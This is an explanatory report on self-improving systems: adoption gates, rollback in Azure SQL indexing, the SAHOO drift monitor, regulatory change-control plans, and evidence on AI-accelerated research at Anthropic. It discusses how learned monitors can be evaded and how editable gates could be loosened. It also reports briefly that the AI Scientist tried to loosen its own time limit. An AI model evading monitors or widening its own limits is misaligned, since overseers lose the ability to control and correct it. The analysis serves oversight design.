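- The gate adopts a candidate only if its verified score has risen and it has withstood deliberate attacks.
- The loop can't edit the gate.
- A single step can reverse any adopted change.
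- The gate adopts nothing on the strength of old test cases alone.
- Scores depend on correct answers, not on the model's stated confidence.

Soni used a program to check all 72 possible combinations of inputs to the gate, and the gate kept the rules in every one. Soni also ran the program on five deliberately faulty versions of the gate, one for each rule, and it detected all five faults. This second test guards against a checker that approves everything because of a bug.

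The 72 cases test whether the gate reaches the right decision from its inputs, not whether those inputs are true. If the bank's alarm left half its false alarms off the list, the gate would receive a higher score and could adopt a harmful change while following all five rules.

Soni also ran the gate with a real language model. The loop adopted a strategy that raised a small model's accuracy on held-out questions from 20% to 70%. In the same run, the gate rejected one candidate that only made the model more confident and another that lowered its accuracy.

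Soni doesn't say how many questions there were. If there were 20, the model went from 4 correct answers to 14. That is unlikely to be pure luck, but its true accuracy afterwards could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The run is even weaker evidence about the gate, because a gate that misses half of all bad candidates would still reject both of the bad ones here a quarter of the time. The gain also seems to come from a single adopted change, so the run doesn't test the rules over many rounds. Soni built the system and graded the results, and calls self-grading the fundamental limitation.

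Testing with deliberate faults is still useful and easy to copy. Each month, the bank could submit candidates it knows are bad, such as an alarm that never goes off or one that omits false alarms from its list. If the gate accepts any of them, staff should stop the loop.

### A trial on a few cards

Tests on stored payments can miss problems with a candidate, such as new code that crashes on live data. The bank can first run the candidate alongside the incumbent without letting the candidate stop any payments. It can then use the candidate for a small share of customers, which engineers call a canary release.

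Suppose the bank picks 5% of its cards at random for the trial. They make about 5,000 payments a day, so a bug that blocked every payment would affect 5,000 payments instead of 100,000. A week's trial of the 0.75 threshold would give these results on average:

| One week, 5% of cards | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.75 | Typical variation by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught, out of 70 | 56 | 59.5 | 3 |
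| False alarms | 280 | 332 | 17 |

A one-week trial is usually enough to notice the extra false alarms, but not to tell whether the new threshold catches more fraud. The trial therefore works best as protection against large failures, after the formal test has shown a gain. It also can't show how fraudsters will react once the whole bank uses the new threshold.

### Automatic indexing in Azure SQL

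Microsoft has used measurement and rollback on a very large scale in its cloud database service, Azure SQL Database. The loop adds and removes indexes, sorted lists that help a database find records without reading a whole table. An index speeds up some searches but slows down changes to the data, because the database has to update the index too.

*Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (Das, Grbic and colleagues, 2019) describes a service that had been available for over two years. The service recommended indexes for every database on Azure SQL Database, created them automatically for a large fraction, and significantly improved the performance of hundreds of thousands.

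According to Microsoft's current documentation, the service waits for a quiet period, makes a change and then measures the queries that customers actually run. The measurement takes between 30 minutes and 72 hours, depending on how often the queries run. If queries slow down, the service reverses the change immediately. It also reverses changes that bring no significant improvement.

The service has hard limits on what it can change. It won't recommend an index that would fill more than 90% of the database's maximum space, or one for a table larger than 10 GB. It removes only duplicate indexes and those unused for 90 days, and never removes indexes that keep entries unique. Index creation and removal are both off by default on new Azure SQL Database servers.

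Measuring the results matters because the proposer relies on estimates. The database predicts how fast a query would run with an index that doesn't exist yet, and it can badly underestimate how many records a step will have to process. *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning* (Wu, Dutt and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that the service reversed around 11% of the indexes it created. That counts only the slowdowns Microsoft detected, so the true share of harmful indexes could be higher.

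Their own experiments suggest what happens without the second check. When they tuned 724 queries by the estimates alone, 46 became significantly slower. Total running time still fell by 47%, from 5.44 hours to 2.88, but one of the 14 databases accounted for most of the saving. In the other 13, the total fell by about 14%. When Wu, Dutt and colleagues added indexes one at a time, as a narrow loop would, the running time for one real-world database rose from 8.73 hours to 13.32.

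Reversing a bad change quickly limits the damage. In an earlier update to the service, Microsoft cut its reaction time to a bad change from about 12 hours to an hour or less. A related feature returns a query to its previous execution plan (the steps the database follows to answer it) if the new plan is slower. To decide whether it is slower, Microsoft repeats a statistical test as more runs come in, and says this reduces both false alarms and missed slowdowns. Repeated testing can raise the number of false alarms, but here a false alarm usually only loses an improvement, because the service goes back to a plan that had worked.

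The safeguard can miss harm to a query that runs only at the end of the month, because that query may not run in the 72 hours after a change. The service also doesn't check or reverse recommendations that an administrator applies by typing the database command directly. *AIM* (Yadav, Valluri and Zaït, 2026) claims a "no regression" guarantee for a similar system at Meta, validated on thousands of databases, but any such guarantee covers only the workload and effects that the system measures.

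The bank also has to wait longer than Azure to find out whether a change to its fraud alarm worked. Azure can measure how long a database query took as soon as it finishes, but the bank may wait weeks for a cardholder to notice a fraud. If the bank takes 45 days to discover that a new threshold loses €850 a day, it will have lost about €38,000 by the time it rolls the change back.

### What rollback can't restore

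Rollback changes what the system does from then on, but it doesn't recover stolen money or bring back customers who left after the alarm stopped their cards. If the threshold was too high for a month, restoring the old one also doesn't fill the gap in the records left by payments that nobody checked during that month.

Restoring one component may not restore the old system. Suppose the loop raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.82 and the bank then retrains the model. The new model may score the same payment differently, so going back to 0.80 may not produce the same decisions as before. The bank has to save the model, threshold, rules and data-processing code together and restore them as a set. It must not restore the budget ledger or the log, because that would give the loop back budget it has already used and erase the record of the mistake.

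The old version may also have become unsuitable if fraudsters have learned how to avoid it or customers' habits have changed. The bank should therefore keep testing recent payments on the last version that staff approved, to check that it is still safe to use. This takes extra computing time but lets the bank find problems before an emergency.

### Several measures that must all hold

Measuring query speed doesn't catch every problem an index can cause, because an index might speed up every query and still break the application that depends on the database. Optimizely's *Create index recommendations from Azure causing issues* warns that an index added by Azure can cause an error that takes down a customer's website.

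A builder can reduce this risk by requiring a candidate to pass each of several measures, so that a good score on one can't make up for a bad score on another. For example, if the bank had allowed the alarm to stop at most 5% of travellers' honest payments, the gate would have rejected the threshold of 0.75, which stopped 6.4% of them.

Each extra measure adds another chance of rejecting a good candidate by mistake. An acceptable candidate with a 90% chance of passing each of five measures passes all five only 59% of the time if the errors are independent. Builders also can't add a measure they haven't thought of, and they can easily miss Optimizely's problem until a website goes down.

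### Monitoring drift with SAHOO

Builders may use a learned monitor for qualities that are hard to turn into a formula. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a language model, Qwen3-8B, that revised its answers for up to 20 cycles. The monitor compares each answer with the original and calculates a Goal Drift Index from changes in meaning (38%), the distribution of outputs (29%), structure (21%) and vocabulary (12%). It should stop the process if the index exceeds 0.44.

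SAHOO also checks explicit constraints, such as a ban on made-up facts, and stops if an answer satisfies none of them. It stops as well if quality changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row, or if the risk of losing earlier gains becomes too high. The basic estimate of that risk is

risk = Φ((best score − allowed drop − predicted score) / usual variation)

Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. Suppose the bank's best daily value so far is €12,250, it allows a drop of €250, and values usually vary by €200. If the trend predicts €12,100 for the next round, the risk of falling below €12,000 is Φ(−0.5), or 31%. The threshold in the experiments was about 80%, so this loop would keep running until the predicted value fell to roughly €11,830, though a bank might want to stop sooner.

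Sahoo and colleagues report these results for 189 tasks, 63 of each kind:

| Task | Quality before | Quality after | Average drift | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| School maths | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

More than half of the 170 violations were fabrications, so one of the problems the monitor was meant to control still occurred while it was running. There was no comparison run without the monitor, so the results don't show how much harm it prevented. The thresholds came from only 18 tasks with three cycles each.

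The paper also gives inconsistent figures for when the loops stopped. It reports in one place that 27.5% of tasks settled within the limit and in another that 91.5% did. It reports 3,780 cycles in total, or 20 per task, although most tasks supposedly settled after about eight. These inconsistencies make it hard to tell whether the stopping rules worked as described.

The experiment's setup is quite different from a self-modifying system because the model revised its answers to a task but not its parameters. The feedback also used a comparison with a reference solution, so the gains might not carry over to new tasks.

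A more basic weakness of a learned monitor is that its index measures how much an answer has changed, not whether the change is bad. Adding one "not" could reverse an answer with little effect on the index, while a thorough, useful rewrite could exceed the limit. If a loop keeps only changes that score well and stay below 0.44, it may select harmful changes that the index doesn't detect. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a system designed to evade the monitor might succeed. It is therefore safer to use a high reading as a reason for a person to review the change than to treat a low reading as evidence that nothing is wrong.

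### Logs and human approval

When something goes wrong, staff need to know which change caused it. Virtual-DBA describes an index that Azure created and later removed because the affected queries were using 108% more computing resources, although the database's total use had risen by only 3.9%. Azure's reports didn't show which query was responsible, so the investigators had to search a separate record to find that the index was slowing down large additions of data.

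A useful log records each candidate, its expected effect, the test data, the scores and the decision. The loop should be able to add entries but not edit or delete them. By default, Microsoft keeps the history of automatic changes for 21 days, though customers can send it elsewhere for longer storage. Keeping it for only 21 days would be too short for the bank, where a fraud may come to light after a month or more.

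Human approval can stop a change that passes every measure but is obviously wrong to someone who reads it. However, more harmful changes get approved as the number of proposals grows. Suppose 2% of the proposals that reach a reviewer are harmful, and a careful reviewer catches 80% of those. With five proposals a week, the reviewer approves about one harmful change a year. With 100 a week, the reviewer approves about 21 a year if just as careful, and about 62 if haste reduces the share caught to 40%.

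Reviewers are likely to rush, because someone who works 40 hours a week and has no other duties can spend only 24 minutes on each proposal if there are 100 a week. They can also easily get into the habit of approving everything, since that would be right 98% of the time.

Soni's program reduces the reviewer's work by requiring each proposed policy change to include a prediction of its effect. For the fraud alarm, the proposer might predict ten more frauds caught and 150 more false alarms a day. If the measured effect doesn't match the prediction, the program closes the proposal. This check filters out changes whose effects the proposer can't predict, but a harmful change with a correct prediction still passes.

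It therefore makes sense to require human approval for a few important decisions, such as the hard range, how heavily a false alarm counts and any change to the gate. Sahoo and colleagues recommend that people also review the logs every 10 to 20 cycles. For a loop that makes one change a month, that would mean a review every 10 to 20 months, which seems too rare for a bank.

### A specification for the fraud alarm

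The bank could combine these safeguards as follows:

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| What the loop may change | Only the threshold. Staff retrain the model and test it separately. |
| Range | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| Size and pace | At most 0.05 per change and one change a month, never more than 0.05 from the last threshold that staff reviewed |
| Evidence of a gain | Staff check new payments that score between the old and proposed thresholds. To lower the threshold, the share of frauds among them must be significantly above 4.76%. To raise it, the share must be significantly below 4.76%. |
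| Error budget | 5% a year, in equal shares for at most 12 tests |
| Other limits | At most 1,100 false alarms a day, and at most 5% of travellers' honest payments stopped |
| Trial | 5% of cards, at random, for one week |
| Random checks | 1% of all other payments that don't set off an alarm |
| Automatic stop | A broken limit, a gap in the log, or a known bad candidate that passes the gate |
| After a stop | The whole system returns to the last version that staff approved, and only a person can restart the loop |
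| Records | The bank keeps the log for at least two years, and the loop can't edit it |
| Staff review | Every three months |
| Who may alter the gate | Two people who don't run the loop, acting together and never during a test. This covers the prices, limits, test data and ledger. |

A fraud caught is worth €100 to the bank and a false alarm costs €5, so a lower threshold pays for itself if more than one in 21 of the extra alarms, or 4.76%, is a fraud. Between 0.75 and 0.80 the share is 10 in 160, or 6.25%. The bank needs to check about 2,650 payments, which takes 17 days, to have an 80% chance of confirming that gain within its share of the error budget.

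The gate would still reject a threshold of 0.75 because of the limit for travellers. If the extra alarms are spread evenly across the range, 0.78 would just pass, with 4.96% of travellers' honest payments stopped. Only 64 payments a day fall between 0.78 and 0.80, so the test would take about six weeks. At two minutes a payment, staff would spend 88 hours on the test, for a gain of €100 a day.

The random checks would add 33 hours of work a day. A gain of €100 a day wouldn't pay for them, so this loop makes financial sense only if the bank needs the checks anyway to discover new kinds of fraud.

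## What do regulators require of products that update themselves?

The bank writes its own rules for the fraud alarm and can change them. The maker of a medical device has less freedom, because a regulator usually has to authorise the device before it goes on sale. That authorisation covers a particular product, and a device that keeps retraining itself soon differs from the one the regulator examined.

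The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. If the maker later changes the device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it generally has to apply again. A maker whose loop made one such change a month would need to apply 12 times a year.

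Makers can avoid the paperwork by selling a model that never changes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that makers in the European Union often do this, although a fixed model gradually loses accuracy as patients and medical practice change. A rule meant to protect patients from untested changes can therefore leave them with an outdated device.

### Predetermined change control plans

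The FDA can authorise future changes to a device when it authorises the device. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes and how the maker will test them. Under a law that Congress passed in December 2022, a change that follows an authorised plan doesn't need a new application.

The FDA explained what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The FDA's August 2025 edition describes the same three parts:

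- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the device should have afterwards. In the 2024 text, the FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test.
- The modification protocol covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It sets the pass mark in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

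The first part of the plan defines what the loop may change, and the second defines the checks a change must pass. The loop can't loosen either one, because changing the plan generally requires a new application. The FDA also asks how the maker will keep test data away from the developers and, if the maker reuses that data, how it will limit what they learn about it. The agency doesn't prescribe a method, so a maker could propose something like the Ladder or collect new cases for every test.

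The guidance isn't binding, and the FDA called the plans "fully optional" in a webinar on its *Final Guidance* (2025). But once the FDA has authorised a plan, departing from it would generally make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA could seize the device or ask a court to stop its sale.

### An alarm in intensive care

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that reads intensive-care patients' signals, such as heart activity, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient's condition starts to become unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. To pass, the new version must produce significantly fewer of them, and its sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

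The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but suppose the original version detects 90% of unstable episodes and the margin is five percentage points. The maker must then show statistically that the new version detects more than 85%. If it actually detects 88%, a test with a 2.5% false-positive rate needs about 1,050 episodes to have an 80% chance of showing that the new version exceeds 85%.

If the new version passes, the maker updates the labelling, tells users about the change, records it and installs the version without applying again. If it fails, the maker must record the failure and leave the old version in place. The maker may repeat the test only if an investigation finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. Without this rule, the maker could keep retesting a poor version until it passed by luck.

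The comparison with the original device also protects against bio-creep. If three updates each lost two percentage points, sensitivity would fall to 88%, 86% and 84%. The third version would be below the limit even though it was only slightly worse than the second. For plans in general, the FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one, which also makes it harder to lose earlier improvements unnoticed.

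In a variation on this example, the FDA supposes that the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before, but the maker notices that it can also predict instability before it begins. The maker would need a new application to advertise this ability, because the plan the FDA authorised included no way of testing predictions.

### What still needs a new application

A maker may also have to apply again if it tests a planned change differently from how its plan specifies. In another of the FDA's examples, software recommends ventilator settings, and the maker retrains it for patients with a particular condition. The plan allows this, but the maker can't use the planned method for establishing the correct answers and substitutes another, so it has to apply again.

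New kinds of input or user can also require a new application. Software that examines photographs of skin may run on new smartphones if the plan allows it and their cameras meet the specified standard. Switching to a heat-sensing camera that the plan doesn't mention requires a new application, as does offering the software directly to patients when the FDA authorised it for doctors.

These limits make the plans much better suited to tuning a known device than to open-ended improvement. A plan can easily cover a loop that changes a threshold within a range. But if a loop rewrites its own code, it could produce changes that nobody had described in advance, and the maker would struggle to explain how to test them.

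### Updates without human release

The guidance covers both manual updates, in which a person takes part, and automatic ones, which the software installs itself. The plan must state which kind the maker intends and how often to expect updates. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but regards them as more complex. It suggests limiting what they may change and advises makers to discuss them with its staff before applying.

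The plan must also state whether an update will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals or patients. For local updates, the maker must explain which conditions justify the difference. In the ventilator example, the retrained model adapts to local experience and goes only to the hospitals concerned. A local model could suit patients better, but each hospital has fewer cases to test it on, and a fault at one may not appear at the others.

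*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. For 72% of the plans, public documents reported all four elements the researchers looked for, including how the maker would notify users. Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers remain unidentified. Some makers may not intend to make changes large enough to need a plan.

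The count doesn't separate automatic updates from manual ones, so it's unclear whether any authorised device updates itself without a person releasing the update. One documented update was to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes it as a locked device, meaning that it doesn't learn while in use. The updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, with no patient's data in both the training and test sets. For subgroups of patients, it also had to perform no worse than the previous version, within a margin. This shows that a maker can use a plan to update a model, but it isn't an example of a device updating itself.

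### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest product rules to "high-risk" systems, which include many used for credit scoring, hiring and product safety. The provider of such a system must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before selling it. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

The same article makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. A change doesn't count as substantial if the provider planned it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plan, but the Act gives much less guidance on what to write. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the description of future changes needs. A provider could describe a range of thresholds precisely or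 write only that it will retrain the model regularly, and it's uncertain how much detail a regulator would require.

For most uses on the Act's own high-risk list, including credit scoring, the provider also does the assessment itself. An FDA reviewer reads a device maker's plan before it takes effect, but a company that sells credit-scoring software may be the only one to check its own plan.

Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and to take suitable measures against any feedback loops. A lender could meet this duty by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject, much as the bank checks random payments, but the Act doesn't name any method.

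The wording may also not cover the feedback in the earlier loan example, because the lender could argue that an accurate prediction isn't biased, even if its own interest rates helped make it true.

These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's own list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The fraud alarm probably won't be affected on either date, because the list covers credit scoring but exempts financial fraud detection.

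Makers of medical devices in the EU must also follow a separate law on device safety, which has its own test for when a change is significant. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes a proposal to add predetermined change control plans to that law. According to the paper, these plans would help only with changes the maker can anticipate, and anticipating changes is often impossible for innovative devices.

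### Rules for bank models

American bank regulators leave far more to the company. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and covers quantitative models, which could include a bank's fraud-scoring model.

Bank regulators expect a bank to validate a model, generally before its first use, and then monitor it by comparing its outputs with real outcomes. If performance moves too far from what the bank expected, the bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. The FDA expects to authorise a significant retraining in advance, while bank regulators treat it mainly as a repair. How often the bank revalidates the model depends partly on how often and how much the model changes.

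The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", in which a model is critically examined by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get it changed. For the fraud alarm, someone outside the team running the loop would be able to question the price of a false alarm or demand random checks.

The guidance isn't enforceable. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they may still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. If a language model chose the fraud alarm's threshold, the guidance could cover the model that scores payments but not the language model that keeps changing the threshold. The agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for tools outside the guidance.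 The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three agencies, announces a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

### What the rules ask of the gate

| | FDA plan | AI Act, Articles 15(4) and 43(4) | US bank guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Optional, but the maker must follow an authorised plan | Binding once the high-risk duties apply | Not enforceable |
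| Who sets the pass mark | The maker, with FDA review | Not specified in these articles | The bank |
| What a new version has to match | The original and the latest version | Not specified in these articles | The bank's own expectations |
| Reused test data | The maker explains how it will prevent bias | Not specified in these articles | No specific rule |
| Feedback from the system's own decisions | Monitoring after release, but no specific rule | The provider must reduce the risk and take measures against it | Monitoring of real outcomes, but no specific rule |
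| Errors over many updates | An assessment of cumulative impact, but no numerical limit | No limit | No limit |

The FDA has the most demanding requirements for a gate, and only the AI Act has a rule specifically about feedback. Neither they nor the bank regulators require an error budget for the whole series of updates. The bank regulators ask about "aggregate" risk, but they mean problems that affect several models at once, such as a shared source of bad data, rather than one model's mistakes adding up over time.

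Suppose the maker of the intensive-care alarm tests 20 new versions, each with a true sensitivity of exactly 85%, the level the test should reject. Each has a 2.5% chance of passing, so if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. If the alarm updated itself every night, a version that should be rejected would almost certainly pass within a year.

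The comparison with the original device still limits the damage. A version that detected only 80% of episodes would almost certainly fail a test on 1,050 of them, however many updates came before it. The missing error budget is therefore a bigger problem under the bank guidance, where a bank may judge a new model against last month's and let small losses build up. The FDA already asks for a statistical plan in every modification protocol, so without a new law its reviewers could ask makers of frequently updated devices to include an error budget.

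## Can a narrow loop grow into general recursive self-improvement?

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, later coined the term "seed AI" for a system that could improve its own intelligence by changing its architecture.

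Improvements get harder to find as a loop runs, because it tends to find the easy ones early. An explosion can happen only if each gain makes the next one easier by enough to outweigh this growing difficulty.

### A model of feedback

A simple equation describes how much the feedback matters:

dc/dt = k × c^r

Here c is the system's capability, dc/dt is how fast it grows, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r measures how strongly the growth rate depends on capability. If r is 0, a better system improves no faster than a worse one. If r is 0.5, a system with four times the capability improves twice as fast, and if r is 1, it improves four times as fast.

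In this model, each doubling of capability takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the next three take:

| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 17 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third doubling | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth doubling | 34 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |

When r is between 0 and 1, each gain speeds up later ones, but each doubling still takes longer than the last. When r is exactly 1, capability grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. With r at 1.5, the equation gives infinite capability after 41 months. Nothing real becomes infinite, so growth would have to slow before then as the system ran short of chips, electricity or data, but it is unclear how far it would get first.

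The value of r depends on how people measure capability. If a system's capability doubles every year, r is 1. Someone who measures the same system by counting doublings sees a rise of one a year and concludes that r is 0. Benchmark scores have no natural unit, so a claim that AI progress has passed r = 1 means little without a definition of c.

### Why most narrow loops stall

The fraud alarm has no feedback of this kind, because catching more fraud doesn't make its proposer any better at choosing thresholds. Its score also has a maximum. An alarm that caught all 200 frauds with no false alarms would be worth €20,000 a day, 67% more than the €12,000 the bank started with, and a loop that only moves the threshold can't reach that.

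A loop that speeds itself up does have feedback, but usually very little. Suppose it saves 1% of its own running time and uses that time to run 1% more experiments. If those experiments are as productive as the earlier ones, they save another 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. The total is

1% + 0.01% + 0.0001% + … = 1% / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 1.01%

The feedback has added a hundredth of a percentage point. Starting from 1%, the savings would total 2% if each were half the size of the last, and 10% if each were nine-tenths of the last. If every round instead saved 1% of the remaining running time, the loop would take half as long after 69 rounds.

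AlphaEvolve cut the training time of Gemini, the model that supplies its proposals, by 1%, which looks like the first term of such a sum. If faster training only allows slightly more of the same kind of search, the feedback is negligible. The outcome could be different if the time saved went into a better Gemini that could propose changes the old one could not. Most of the debate about recursive self-improvement (RSI) therefore concerns improvements to the proposer.

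### What would widen a loop

Five changes would make a narrow loop more like the process Good described. Systems from earlier sections already have some of them:

| Change | What it adds | Closest example so far |
|---|---|---|
| A general proposer | Candidates that nobody listed beforehand | Autoresearch and AlphaEvolve, which use general language models |
| A proposer that the loop can edit | Gains that help to produce later gains | Hyperagents, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its code but not its language model |
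| A gate that the loop can edit | Harder tests when the old ones become too easy, but possibly also easier ones | The Red Queen Gödel Machine |
| Open-ended goals | Tasks that the system chooses for itself | The AI Scientist, which proposes its own experiments, but only in machine learning |
| More computing power | More and larger experiments | AlphaEvolve, which frees capacity in Google's data centres, though Google decides what to run there |

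A general proposer doesn't widen a loop much by itself, as autoresearch shows. An editable gate raises a harder problem. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, describes RSI as asking an AI to create a better "child", then asking the child to do the same. He asks how anyone would know what counts as better. If each AI also refines the definition for the next, the AIs a few generations later could be very different from the original. Zittrain thinks this also shows how hard it is to get such a process going.

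In practice, people make most of the changes that widen a loop's scope. The bank might let a language model edit the alarm's code because threshold changes no longer help, then let it rewrite its own instructions because its suggestions have become repetitive. Someone would have to grant access and pay for the computing at each step. A loop can loosen its own limits only if it can write to the file that sets them. The AI Scientist, for example, tried to loosen its time limit when its experiments exceeded it.

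An AI laboratory has a version of all five changes if its staff count as part of the loop. Its models help write the code that trains their successors, the staff replace tests that have become too easy, and the company buys more computing power every year. The best evidence about recursive self-improvement therefore comes from the laboratories.

### Does a better agent become a better improver?

An agent can get better at its task without getting better at improving agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine is some evidence that both abilities can improve together, because progress stalled in the control run where only the original agent wrote the changes.

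That system is a favourable case, though, because editing code was both its task and the way it improved itself. A fraud alarm lacks this advantage because spotting a stolen card is a different skill from designing a detector. Even in a coding agent, a feature such as replacing part of a file might help with every edit without helping the agent decide which edits are worth making.

A more direct test would be the comparison Luo and colleagues ask for, in which the first and last agents in a lineage each improve a copy of the same fresh agent.

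### More code at Anthropic

In *When AI builds itself*, the AI company Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, largely because Anthropic's Claude models wrote much of it. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, nevertheless argues that researchers are plausibly more than twice as productive as they would be without AI. Others at METR disagree, mainly about bottlenecks. Suppose coding took half of an engineer's time in 2024, and every project needs fixed amounts of code and other work. Even if coding became instant, the engineer could finish only twice as many projects, which would need only twice as much code.

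An eightfold rise doesn't fit that picture. Perhaps coding used to take at least seven-eighths of the time, or extra code can replace some of the other work. Running ten quick experiments, for example, might save a week of thinking about which one to run. Much of the extra code may also not be very useful. In a reply to Kwa, one reader suggests that engineers can now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

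Staff surveys have been no more conclusive. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of its models and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also found that people answer such questions unreliably.

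### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on much more direct evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for over 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

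The main measurement uses an index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had risen on this index since October 2025 with how fast they rose before then:

| Estimate | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
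| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old rate, so it made about as much progress in one year as the old rate would have produced in two. The figure for all developers is lower. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

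Much of the case for a lasting change in the rate depends on models the public hasn't seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. An earlier Anthropic estimate without the newest models was 1.7. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been a single jump, with the Mythos model, and no lasting change in the rate.

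METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure very uncertain. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, the rate without AI would have been about 1.2, so AI would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6. The same calculation with the estimate for all developers gives a factor of only 1.3.

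In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model gave a much larger average estimate, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

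The two figures could both be right, however. If 55% of the work went 12 times as fast and the rest didn't change, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. Making that 55% instant would raise the overall speedup only to about 2.2 times. Any large further speedup would have to come from the other 45%, which might include choosing what to work on or waiting for experiments to finish.

METR's interviews suggest that such work still depends on people. The staff interviewed said that AI mostly assists researchers and can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. But they described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

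The index could mislead in either direction. It covers well-specified tasks with easily checked results, the kind an automatic gate handles best, and progress on them could easily outpace progress on work that is hard to score. The earlier rate may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look more impressive. But progress could speed up further if Anthropic automates more of its research.

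### What METR could not publish

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says the company removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. thezvi quotes METR as saying it submitted a report of about 100 pages, and suggests that Congress ask to see the full version.

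Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defends the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would help competitors go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This is a reasonable argument for keeping research methods secret. It is less convincing as a reason to redact the overall estimates, though even those might reveal how much a technique helps.

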